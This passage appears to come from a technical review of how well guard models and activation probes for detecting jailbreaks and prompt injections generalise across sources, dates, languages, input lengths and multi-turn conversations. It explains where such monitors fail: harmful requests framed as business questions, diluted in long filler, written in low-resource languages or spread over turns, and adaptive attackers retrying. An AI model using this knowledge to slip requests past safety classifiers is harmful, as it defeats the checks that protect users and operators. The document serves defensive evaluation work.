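The assumption can't change recall on the new prompts by more than about 7 points. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap in accuracy shrinks to about a 3-point gap in recall, which is well within the margin of error for so few prompts. This model missed most attacks of both kinds. Qwen3Guard's gap remains, at about 61 points, and so does WildGuard's.

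Contamination could explain those gaps, but so could harder prompts. Most of the new prompts present a harmful aim as an ordinary business or research request. Young describes the public ones as explicit and easy to recognise from their wording. Across all the models, 96.8% of the verdicts on attacks framed as corporate business were wrong, compared with 9% to 28% on the JailbreakBench categories. Young wrote the new prompts to probe suspected weaknesses, so they were probably harder than a typical new collection.

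The models may also have been following different policies. One of Young's examples of a new prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many policies would allow. Annotators agreed closely on the labels for the new prompts, so they applied Young's rule consistently, but each guard's own policy may not forbid the same requests.

Two more sets of prompts would help to separate these explanations: newly written requests as blunt as the public ones, and public requests reworded as business or research questions. A guard that had memorised public prompts should do worse on the new blunt requests. If a guard handled those well but missed the reworded public ones, the framing would more likely be the problem. Where a developer has published the training data, testers can also check for contamination directly. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026)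 does this by comparing a released detector's training data with the benchmark cited as evidence that it works.

### Attacks recorded after a cutoff date

When data are split by date, the classifier trains on everything up to a certain day and is tested on what came later. The test attacks are therefore ones people went on to use, rather than ones a researcher chose or invented. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

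Retraining the detector every week prevented nearly all of this decline, even though it used its own predictions as labels for the new data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the fixed one. Piet and colleagues conclude that general-purpose jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up with them.

The same detector did far worse on attack families missing from the whole dataset, catching 12% of prompts made with GCG and 9% of those made with AutoDAN. Both methods generate attacks automatically, whereas all the jailbreaks in the detector's training data were supposed to be written by people. A date split can therefore give reassuring results if the attacks of the following months resemble earlier ones, but those results don't show how the detector would handle a sudden change in technique.

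The dataset itself probably makes the decline look smaller than it was, for several reasons:

- About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are samples from only 76 templates, combined with different harmful requests. Piet and colleagues drew them according to votes on a jailbreak-sharing website, so a popular template from March could appear again in October.
- The benign prompts all come from WildChat, while nearly all the jailbreaks come from other collections. A detector that recognises the collection would do well in any month.
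- Meta released Llama-3.2 in 2024, so its pretraining data may include jailbreaks from the months that the detector was not supposed to have seen.

The results also come from 2023 jailbreaks, and today's attacks may change at a different rate. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a more current test. Its benchmark includes 32,187 web pages with injections found on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Each page is paired with a copy that lacks the injection, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising the type of page.

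Chen and colleagues describe each injection by its type, its position on the page and the attacker's goal. They had seen 481 combinations of these by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. One type, role manipulation, rose from 21% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. But a new combination isn't necessarily a new technique. There are 2,592 possible combinations of the 24 types, 18 positions and six goals, and many of the new ones may be known attacks in new positions on the page.

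A developer could train on the injections from 2025 and test on those from 2026, which would split the roughly 30,600 distinct injections almost in half. It would help to report recall separately for combinations that first appeared in 2026, because a drop only on those would mean the detector depends on having seen similar attacks. If recall falls just as much on older combinations, something else about the pages or the wording has changed.

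But even fresh data from live websites leaves out some attacks. Chen and colleagues started with pages that an existing classifier had flagged or that matched one of 25 text patterns, and kept those that three language models mostly agreed were attacks. An injection that the classifier missed and that matched none of the patterns would not be in the benchmark. Recall on the later injections therefore covers only attacks that other detectors could already find, so it is probably higher than recall on all attacks.

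### Attackers who adapt

None of these tests includes attackers who adapt to the classifier. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. Fomin warns that leave-one-source-out testing doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt, and cites Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks defeated twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

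If a classifier catches 95% of the attacks in a withheld source, it misses 5 in every 100. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would get through at least once 64% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an operator may block the account after a few failures, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. The 5% is an average over other people's recorded attacks, so it doesn't limit how often someone can succeed by adapting each attempt to the result of the last.

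Adaptive tests are limited by the testers' skill, time and knowledge of the classifier. Even if the testers fail to evade the classifier, a better-equipped attacker might succeed. Adaptive tests also provide little evidence about false alarms on a new service, so they can't replace tests on withheld sources.

Using a dataset of adaptive attacks also doesn't make a test adaptive. The LLMail emails came from a challenge in which people adapted their attacks to the defences they faced, but those people can't respond to Fomin's probe when it is tested on their emails. A fixed withheld source, however recent or varied, is a sample of past attacks and doesn't adapt to the classifier being tested.

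## Do withheld sources test for other languages?

A withheld English source doesn't show how a classifier handles other languages. That takes a source in a new language, which usually also has different collectors and a different type of attack. A non-English test may not involve a language that is new to the classifier. For example, Gajewska's misogyny classifiers were both trained and tested on Polish comments.

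When Yanismiraoui, the multilingual jailbreak collection in Fomin's benchmark, was the withheld source, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 55.8% of its 1,034 prompts. The languages may not explain this low rate. The same probe did much better on the other jailbreak collection, WildJailbreak, but it did even worse on HarmBench, which is in English.

Recall on Yanismiraoui also varies a lot when the prompts stay the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 50.7% to 66.3% depending on which layer and token position the probe used. On Llama-3.3-70B, it was 50.2% at layer 50, 40 points below WildJailbreak, and 77.5% at layer 79, 13 points below. Fomin doesn't break the results down by language, so readers can't check whether recall was lower for some languages than others.

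A high score would have been just as hard to interpret, because the collection has no benign prompts, so a classifier could get a perfect score by flagging all non-English text.

### Crossing source with language

To separate the effects, a tester needs at least two sources, each in English and in a second language. The classifier trains on English examples from one source, and the tester then scores it on all four combinations. Here is an invented example with AUCs:

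| | English | Translated | Loss from translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training source, new examples | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Withheld source | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

From the best score to the worst, the classifier loses 28 points. Changing only the source costs 10 points, and changing only the language costs 8. If the two losses simply added up, the translated withheld source would score 0.80. It scores 0.70, so the remaining 10 points come from changing both together. In symbols, if A is the AUC, the subscripts t and w mean the training and withheld source, and e and f mean English and the other language, this last part is

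(A_we − A_wf) − (A_te − A_tf) = 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10

A tester who had only the withheld English source and the translated training source would have seen scores of 0.88 and 0.90, and would probably have expected much better than 0.70.

However, the size of the joint effect depends on the scale. Translation raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 2% to 10% on the training source and from 12% to 30% on the withheld one. The increase is larger on the withheld source in percentage points, but larger on the training source in relative terms (fivefold, compared with two and a half times). It is therefore best to publish all four scores along with any split.

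The examples translated from the training source must come from test prompts, not from prompts that the classifier trained on. If a collection is already in another language, the tester can translate it into English to get the missing English comparison. If recall on Yanismiraoui stayed near 56% in English, language would be an unlikely cause of the misses.

### A probe that seems to work in every language

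Language models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Burmese.

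Aziz and colleagues wanted to know whether the models failed to recognise the harm or recognised it without refusing. Using only the high-resource languages, they subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They then scored every prompt by how far its activation lay in the direction of that difference. The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, and the AUC was above 0.85 in most languages.

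But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so thresholds set on high-resource languages often worked badly. Choosing a new threshold with just one or two labelled examples per class from the target language often improved F1. An operator could easily do this, but a test that uses those examples no longer withholds the language completely.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that the good separation depends on *easy negatives*, which are benign prompts that look nothing like the harmful ones. They trained logistic-regression probes on English prompts and tested them on translations into nine languages. In the easy condition, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the benign ones from Alpaca's ordinary instructions. In the hard condition, both came from XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble its unsafe ones. Each condition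 had 200 harmful and 250 benign prompts. The paper at one point calls the harmful XSTest prompts "safe requests", but the experiment treats them as harmful.

These are the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B, with the drop for a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, in the last column:

| Language | Resource level | Easy negatives | Hard negatives | Drop | Drop on Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
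| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.005 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Vietnamese | Middle | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Arabic | Middle | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Hindi | Middle | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.204 | 0.216 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.208 | 0.173 |
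| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.416 | 0.365 |

On Qwen, the average drop was 0.276 in the low-resource languages, compared with 0.042 in the middle group, 0.017 in the high-resource group and 0.003 in English. The 95% interval for Amharic with hard negatives runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have done no better than chance.

Easy negatives hide the failure because a probe can separate AdvBench from Alpaca using very little of a prompt's meaning. Prompt length alone gives an AUC of 0.688 on that pair, compared with 0.534 on XSTest. Topic probably helps much more. If a model represents only that a Swahili prompt mentions killing, a probe can distinguish that prompt from a request for a recipe. To distinguish a question about killing a person from one about killing a computer process, the model must also represent the object of the verb.

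The layers that worked best in English fit this explanation. In Aya, which has 32 layers, layer 3 worked best for easy negatives and layer 20 for hard negatives. The easy distinction was apparently available within the first few layers.

In this experiment, the harmful prompts changed along with the benign ones, so the drop may have occurred partly because XSTest's harmful prompts are harder to recognise. Scoring those harmful prompts against Alpaca in each language would isolate the effect of the benign prompts.

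Neither condition withholds a source. The hard-negative probe was trained on XSTest in English and tested on translations of it, and the 0.997 in English is a cross-validation score within XSTest. The results therefore fill only the top row of the crossed design. To fill the bottom row, a tester could train a probe on AdvBench and Alpaca in English, then test it on XSTest in English and in Swahili.

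Balani and Panda's results show that an English-trained probe ranks prompts badly in low-resource languages, which resetting a threshold can't fix. They conclude that the model's representation of harm itself gets worse in these languages. But in Swahili, for example, the model might represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along a different direction, which the English probe would miss. Training and cross-validating a probe on Swahili prompts would help to settle this.

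### When translation changes the label

A poor translation can also cause a drop like this. If it makes a harmful request harmless or meaningless, the original label no longer fits the prompt, and a classifier that passes it is marked wrong. Hard negatives are especially vulnerable, since a single word may separate them from harmful prompts, and mistranslating that word can remove the difference.

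A rough calculation shows how bad the translations would have to be. Suppose a share q of the harmful prompts become indistinguishable from benign ones, and the probe ranks the rest as well as it does in English. The AUC is then

(1 − q) × 0.997 + q × 0.5

q must be about 42% to reach Swahili's 0.786 and about 88% to reach Amharic's 0.561. If the translator garbled harmful and benign prompts at the same rate, about 24% of each would be enough for Swahili. These error rates are high, but Balani and Panda used a small translation model with 600 million parameters, so translation errors could plausibly explain part of the drop.

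They checked for this by translating the prompts back into English and measuring how closely the results matched the originals with chrF, a score based on shared sequences of characters. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, yet their AUCs fell by 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. Swahili and Mandarin both scored about 62, with drops of 0.204 and 0.035. Translation quality, as measured by chrF, therefore can't fully explain the differences between languages.

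However, the same model translated in both directions, so it may have used a wrong word in Telugu and then turned that word back into the right English one. Even a good automatic score doesn't show that a harmful request is still harmful after translation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) makes this point about COMET-Kiwi, another automatic measure, which gave similar scores (0.858 to 0.881) to the paper's translations into five Indian languages. Native speakers also reviewed a small sample of those translations. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports native speakers' ratings of 50 prompts per language for naturalness and fidelity to the original.

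For a classifier test, native speakers should also label a sample of the translated prompts as harmful or benign without seeing the original labels. The tester can then recalculate the AUC on the prompts where the two sets of labels agree. If the Swahili AUC stayed near 0.79 on those prompts, translation errors would no longer be a good explanation for it.

Another possible cause is how the model splits words into tokens. On these prompts, Qwen uses 8.2 tokens in Telugu for each English word in the original, but only 1.1 in Mandarin. After adjusting for chrF, the drop was still correlated with resource level (r = 0.70, p = 0.04), but also adjusting for token counts reduced the correlation to 0.28, which is not significant. Token counts don't explain everything either, because Qwen uses slightly more tokens for Hindi than for Amharic, yet the drop is far smaller for Hindi. Nine languages,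 only three of them low-resource, are too few to separate these causes.

### Translated prompts and prompts written by native speakers

Even a perfect translation of an English dataset contains only what its English-speaking authors thought of. *SEA-Guard* (2026) notes that translated data often leaves out Southeast Asian food, traditions and history. Text written by native speakers can fill this gap, but it is also a new source, so a direct comparison with translated text mixes the effect of the local content with the effect of the new source.

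*SingGuard* (2026) gives results for Llama Guard 3 on two multilingual benchmarks: PolyGuardPrompts, which has the same prompts in many languages, and RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts collected in several languages. The guard caught a smaller share of harmful prompts on RTP-LX than on PolyGuardPrompts (29% against 58%) but a larger share of harmful replies (64% against 57%), so the results don't consistently suggest that translations make the task too easy. The benchmarks also differ in what they count as harmful, so neither comparison isolates the effect of native text.

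In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) come much closer to the crossed design. For one subset, they took 600 prompts from three English safety benchmarks, machine-translated them into seven Southeast Asian languages, and had bilingual annotators correct the translations. For another, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts about local topics, each in both English and their own language. Every score in a local language therefore has an English counterpart from the same subset.

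The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is nearly the same as average precision. On average, models lost 5.7 points between English and the local languages on the translated prompts, and 6.1 points on the natively written ones. The table shows the losses by language for three guards, calculated from the published scores:

| Language | Llama Guard 3 8B, translated | Llama Guard 3 8B, native | Llama Guard 4 12B, translated | Llama Guard 4 12B, native | OpenAI Moderation, translated | OpenAI Moderation, native |
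|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 8.2 | 4.3 | 17.2 | 18.7 | 29.7 | 37.6 |
| Tamil | 3.3 | 1.3 | 16.4 | 22.6 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| Thai | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Tagalog | 3.9 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Malay | 2.7 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Indonesian | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | −1.0 |
| Vietnamese | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The language matters more than whether the prompts are translated. These guards lose almost nothing on Vietnamese, but two of them lose 16 points or more on both Burmese and Tamil, whether the prompts are native or translated. On average, Llama Guard 3 loses less on native prompts than on translated ones, while Llama Guard 4 loses more, so native text isn't consistently harder.

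In the local languages, Llama Guard 3 averages 95.7 on native prompts and 90.4 on translated ones. Most of this 5.3-point difference comes from the source of the prompts rather than native speakers' wording, because a 3.4-point difference remains when both sets are in English (97.3 compared with 93.9).

OpenAI's service failed almost completely in Burmese, flagging none of the prompts in either subset. The published false-positive rates imply that about 58% of the translated prompts are harmful, so a random ordering would score about 58. The service scored 58.3 in Burmese, so its loss of 29.7 points on the translated prompts is about as large as it could be.

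AUPRC can also hide failures caused by the threshold. On the native prompts about Myanmar, ShieldGemma 9B had an AUPRC of 98.4 in English and 91.7 in Burmese. But the published F1 scores imply that, at its default threshold, it caught about 52% of the harmful English prompts and only 9% of the Burmese ones. Much of this gap looks like the downward shift in scores that Aziz and colleagues found inside language models, and a lower threshold for Burmese would probably catch many of the missed prompts.

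Averages over many languages hide such cases too. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports results for a small multilingual guard on 1,709 conversations, each available in 17 languages. The guard missed 22.2% of harmful replies in Hindi and 4.6% in English, while the published counts imply that it missed about 7% overall. Differences in content can't explain the gap between languages, because the conversations are the same in each. However, the developers used failures on the benchmark to generate extra training data, so these figures don't show how the guard would do on a withheld source.

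### Local content and local rules

Native data may also be labelled under a different policy. In a third subset, Tasawong and colleagues generated prompts about things people should not do in each country and asked annotators to judge them by local norms. Thai annotators disagreed, for instance, about whether criticising the royal family is safe. The researchers labelled prompts without a clear majority "sensitive" and counted them as safe when scoring the guards.

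Llama Guard 3's AUPRC on the English versions of these prompts was only 56.7, which the researchers attribute to a lack of cultural knowledge. When they excluded the sensitive prompts, it rose to 89.9. Excluding those prompts removes many difficult cases and raises the share of harmful prompts among the rest, which by itself increases AUPRC. The low score is therefore weak evidence about cultural knowledge, and it isn't evidence about language because the text is in English.

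*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a way to vary local content separately from language. It compares English prompts, their translations, and localised versions that replace one detail with a local one and may reword the text around it. The translated and localised prompts have the same language, template and original request. The tests used language models rather than guards, and whether localised prompts did more damage than translated ones depended on the model. A guard test could use the same three versions and localise benign prompts in the same way, but it would still need native writers to cover harms that have no English original.

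## Do withheld sources test for long inputs?

Withholding a source tests a classifier on long inputs only if the source contains them, and few publicly available safety datasets do. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) collects 17 safety benchmarks whose average prompt length ranges from 8 words (XSTest) to 182 words (S-Eval). If every source contains only short prompts, a classifier could do well on each withheld source and still miss a harmful request in a 10,000-word document.

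Adding one long source to the pool may not help. If the only long texts are benign emails, the classifier can learn that length is a sign of harmless text.

### Dilution and accumulated false alarms

Many classifiers score each token or passage and then combine the scores. Suppose a classifier averages its token scores and flags any text with an average above 0. A harmful request has 50 tokens that score +4 each, and every benign token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 1.5, so the classifier flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens the average is −0.975, so the prompt passes. With n tokens in total, the average is

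(50 × 4 − (n − 50)) / n = 250/n − 1

which falls below 0 once the text is longer than 250 tokens. The request gets the same token scores as before, but the benign text dilutes them.

Taking the maximum instead of the average avoids dilution, but it gives a benign text more chances to trigger a false alarm. If a classifier checks k independent windows of text, each with a false-positive rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

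1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A rate of 0.1% per window becomes about 18% over 200 windows. To keep the rate for the whole text at 1%, the rate per window would have to be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

Real windows aren't independent. Chen, Wu and Hu split texts into chunks, ran six guard models on each chunk, and flagged the text if any chunk was flagged. These are the average false-positive rates, with the number of chunks in brackets:

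| Text length, words | 64-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 21.8% (4) | 14.2% (1) |
| 4,096 | 44.3% (64) | 22.2% (8) |
| 32,768 | 75.5% (512) | 34.9% (64) |

If errors were independent across chunks, a rate of 21.8% over four chunks would mean about 6% per chunk, and nearly every text with 512 chunks would be flagged. The actual rate was 75.5%, so the errors must cluster in some texts. The experiment probably understates the problem for ordinary documents, because most of each text was Wikipedia filler, and the researchers had already removed any passage of it that any of several guards flagged.

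Some designs lie between the two extremes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that flags an input if any window is unsafe, but uses overlapping windows so that a request on a boundary still appears whole in one of them. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) averages the two highest-scoring windows. If one harmful window scores 4 and the rest score −1, the average is 1.5, however long the text is. If one benign window scores 0.5 by chance and the rest score −1, the average is −0.25, which avoids the false alarm that using the maximum score would cause.

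### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In January 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of probes that use Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The team used long inputs only for testing, except with one comparison probe, which also trained on them.

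The long inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens. The team made both the attacks and the benign prompts by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories. They removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the underlying requests matched ones in the short training data. This left a fairly clean test of length, but not of a new source, because the long and short attacks came from the same collection of requests.

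Each probe computes a value vⱼ for token j, and some also compute an attention score sⱼ that sets the token's weight. The main designs differ in how they combine the values:

| Probe | Score for a text of n tokens |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ |
| Attention | Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) |
| MultiMax | maxⱼ vⱼ |
| Rolling window | The highest attention average over any 10 consecutive tokens |

All but the mean probe have several *heads*, each with its own values, and add up the results.

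Attention weighting means dilution takes a longer input, but doesn't prevent it. Suppose each harmful token in the earlier example has an attention score 5 higher than a benign one, which gives it about 148 times the weight. In a 10,000-token input, the 50 harmful tokens get 43% of the weight and the classifier's score is 1.14. In a million-token input, the same 50 tokens get less than 1% of the weight and the classifier's score falls to −0.96.

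The results follow this pattern:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% (97–100) | 0.5% (0.2–1.3) |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% (83–91) | 0.0% (0–0.5) |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% (0.4–3.7) | 1.2% (0.6–2.2) |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% (0.1–2.4) | 7.8% (6.1–9.8) |
| Rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% (1.5–6.1) | 1.2% (0.7–2.3) |
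| Trained as attention, used as MultiMax | 8.4% | 0.0% (0–1.6) | 44.0% (41–47) |

The team published no intervals for these individual rates, so the 95% intervals in brackets are approximate. They assume 812 long benign inputs, as published, and 231 long attacks, a number inferred from the percentages. They account only for variation from sampling prompts. The team trained each design 100 times and kept the run with the lowest validation error, so another set of runs could give different results.

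The attention and rolling-window probes miss similar shares of short attacks (10.0% and 8.6%), but their miss rates on long attacks differ by 85 percentage points. Testing on short sources would not have revealed this gap, even if those sources had been withheld from training.

The probe in the last row flagged 1.9% of short benign coding prompts but 44.0% of the long inputs built from prompts of the same kind, which shows false alarms accumulating. The rolling-window probe avoids most of these false alarms because a single unusual token has less effect on an average over ten tokens.

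Some of these errors may come from thresholds rather than rankings. The team set each threshold by minimising a weighted error on validation data with no long inputs. The short benign prompts also differed in topic, since all the test prompts were about coding and none of the validation prompts were. In the first example, a benign text averages −1 and a long harmful one −0.975, so a threshold between them would still separate them if there were no noise. The attention probe flagged no long benign inputs, so a lower threshold might have caught more long attacks. An AUC on the long inputs alone, or recall at a matched false-positive rate, would show how many more.

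Thresholds also affect the rolling-window probe's measured performance. When the team put less weight on missed attacks, the probe missed 10.0% of long attacks instead of 3.0%, and flagged 0.4% of long benign inputs instead of 1.2%. The team may also have selected a different training run under the new weights, so the threshold may not explain the whole change.

The team found another probe design with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. This probe missed 4.8% of long attacks, but the search used some long examples to compare candidate designs, so length was not fully withheld. The team cites the probe's good results on other datasets as evidence against contamination. Those datasets had the same distribution in training and testing, so the results don't show whether the search had fitted the design to long inputs.

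The rolling-window probe had a better design but still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Training the attention probe on long inputs made little difference to the share of multi-turn attacks it missed (29%, compared with 36%) and cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The team concludes that broad generalisation needs both a suitable design and varied training data.

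David and Fomin later included probes from the same family in their leave-one-source-out tests, but the sources they withheld, such as HarmBench and WildJailbreak, consist largely of short prompts. Google DeepMind had tested new lengths only within one source. Neither study shows how the probes handle a long input from a new source. Measuring that requires a crossed test of source and length, like the one for source and language.

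### Testing the same passage at different lengths

A proper length test puts the same passage into contexts of different lengths. A dataset of long documents isn't enough, because the documents will also differ from the short prompts in topic, format and type of harm.

Chen, Wu and Hu did this with harmful and benign passages from their 17 benchmarks. They surrounded the passages with Wikipedia text to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words, and placed them at five positions, from the very start to the very end. They tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose version. Average recall over the 15 configurations fell from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768. The table shows how much four of the guards differ:

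| Guard | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 | Recall, 32,768 | False positives, 256 | False positives, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |

At 256 words, WildGuard seems slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard on both measures. At 4,096 words, it catches 68 points fewer of the harmful passages.

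About 40% of WildGuard's outputs at 32,768 words were not valid verdicts, and the researchers counted each of these as an error when calculating its false-positive rate. An operator might instead block such inputs or run the guard again, so a tester should report invalid outputs separately.

To separate dilution from length, Chen, Wu and Hu also filled whole inputs with copies of one harmful passage. Average recall then fell by 18 points between the shortest and longest inputs, compared with 51 points when they used Wikipedia filler. Dilution therefore seems to be the main cause of the drop. But repeating the passage gives the guard many more chances to detect the harm, which may hide part of the effect of length.

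Recall also depends on where a passage appears in the prompt. In prompts of 256 words, recall was about 7 points higher for passages at the start or end than for those in between. At 16,384 words, the difference was 31 points. A test that puts every attack at the end would miss most of this problem.

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three general language models to list the harmful sentences in prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens, varying the prompt length and the share and position of harmful sentences. Recall fell as the prompts grew, and the models generally found harmful sentences more reliably near the beginning. Checking sentences one at a time gave higher recall but many false alarms. The published figures imply that Llama-3-8B flagged about 30% of the non-toxic comments in one dataset of online comments. At that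 rate, ten independent benign comments would produce at least one false alarm 97% of the time.

To add a length test to a source-held-out evaluation, a tester can take these steps:

1. Take harmful and benign passages from the withheld source and score them alone.
2. Place each passage in the same benign contexts at several lengths, such as 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 words, and at the start, middle and end.
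3. Score the benign contexts without any inserted passage.
4. Apply a threshold chosen before the test, and report recall, false-positive rate and AUC separately for each length.

Scoring the passages alone shows which misses are not caused by length. The contexts should come from the kind of text the classifier will process in use. When Chen, Wu and Hu used real chat conversations instead of Wikipedia as context, average recall for six guards fell from 69% to 27% as length increased over the same range. With computer code, it fell from 84% to 49%.

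A test needs benign text at every length, because false alarms don't always increase with length. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) measured how often prompt-injection guards flagged extracts of ordinary legal contracts. Some, including Deepset's detector, flagged nearly everything once the extract reached 16 to 24 tokens. Another flagged short extracts much more often than long ones, and its flag rate fell 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. Most guards flagged almost nothing at any length.

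The tester also has to check that the whole input reaches the classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that most guards have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and software may silently cut off the rest. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), the guard's input begins with the policy and ends with the message to be judged, so cutting either end removes something essential. If the harmful passage was cut off, the miss still matters to the operator, but a better way of combining scores would not fix it.

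Inserted passages can't represent every kind of long input. The harm in a real document may be spread over several pages, and a passage that is harmful alone may be harmless when a news report quotes it. Testing those cases still requires naturally long documents with their own labels.

### Conversations with several turns

In a conversation, each message can look harmless while the whole adds up to a harmful request. Labelled single prompts can't test whether a classifier detects this, and existing multi-turn datasets can make it look easier to detect than it is. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found that in one version of the CoSafe dataset every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so counting user turns alone gives an AUC of 1.

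One benchmark consists of conversations with eight user turns, in which each attack is paired with a benign conversation of the same length on the same topic. Small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both reached an AUC of about 1 on a version of the benchmark reworded by a language model. On 972 conversations with human-written attacks, all with three user turns, Qwen3Guard's AUC was 0.997 and Llama Guard 3's was 0.695.

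The second test matches attacks and benign conversations by number of turns, but all 750 attacks come from CoSafe and all 222 benign conversations come from ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chats. Qwen3Guard may have separated them by topic or style without tracking how each conversation developed. A tester could check this by scoring each turn separately. If each conversation's highest single-turn score gave the same AUC, the test would not require the guard to combine information across turns.

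Google DeepMind's benign conversations were a harder comparison because they imitated multi-turn attacks but never became malicious. The rolling-window probe flagged 11.5% of them. The published percentages imply that the set contained only 61 conversations, so the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 6% to 22%.

Multi-turn results also depend on which message the guard scores. *LLaVAShield* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 4 scores only the speaker of the last turn in each call, so the researchers ran it twice per conversation, once for the user and once for the assistant. A test should state which speaker it scores, how much of the history the guard receives, and whether the guard runs once at the end or after every turn.

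Running the classifier after every turn can stop an attack earlier, but false alarms accumulate. If each benign turn has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, about 18% of benign 20-turn conversations will be flagged at least once. The false-positive rate per conversation therefore matters as much as the rate per turn, and testers should report it for each range of conversation lengths. They should also report how many turns an attack lasts before the classifier flags it.

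## How should a transfer gain be reported?

A transfer gain is how much better one method, training set or model does than another on withheld sources. Its size depends on what the new method is compared with as much as on the method itself. David and Fomin's study of instructions added after the user's prompt shows this well, because they tried several comparisons and published scores for each dataset.

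Tillman and Mossing (2025) used the technique slightly earlier, in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They asked a version of ChatGPT-4o whether a passage contained, for example, violence, and trained a probe on the activations that followed the question. These prompted probes did better than ordinary ones, including when training and test passages differed in language or chat format. But all the passages came from one moderation collection, so the test withheld no source. The two kinds of probe also differed in input format, not just in the question. Tillman and Mossing converted conversations to plain text for the prompted probe but kept them in the model's own chat format for the ordinary one.

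### Seven suffixes

David and Fomin call the added instruction a suffix. The language model processes the user's prompt and then the suffix, and the probe reads the activations at the suffix's last token. The system then discards the suffix, so it doesn't affect the reply to the user.

The seven suffixes are similar in length and begin with the same words. The table gives the change in AUC, in points, compared with no suffix. Each figure is an average over the nine withheld datasets that contain attacks, with each dataset's attacks ranked against the shared benign pool.

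| Suffix | What it tells the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Neutral | Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Decide | Make a decision, with no set answer format | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Grammar | Classify by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
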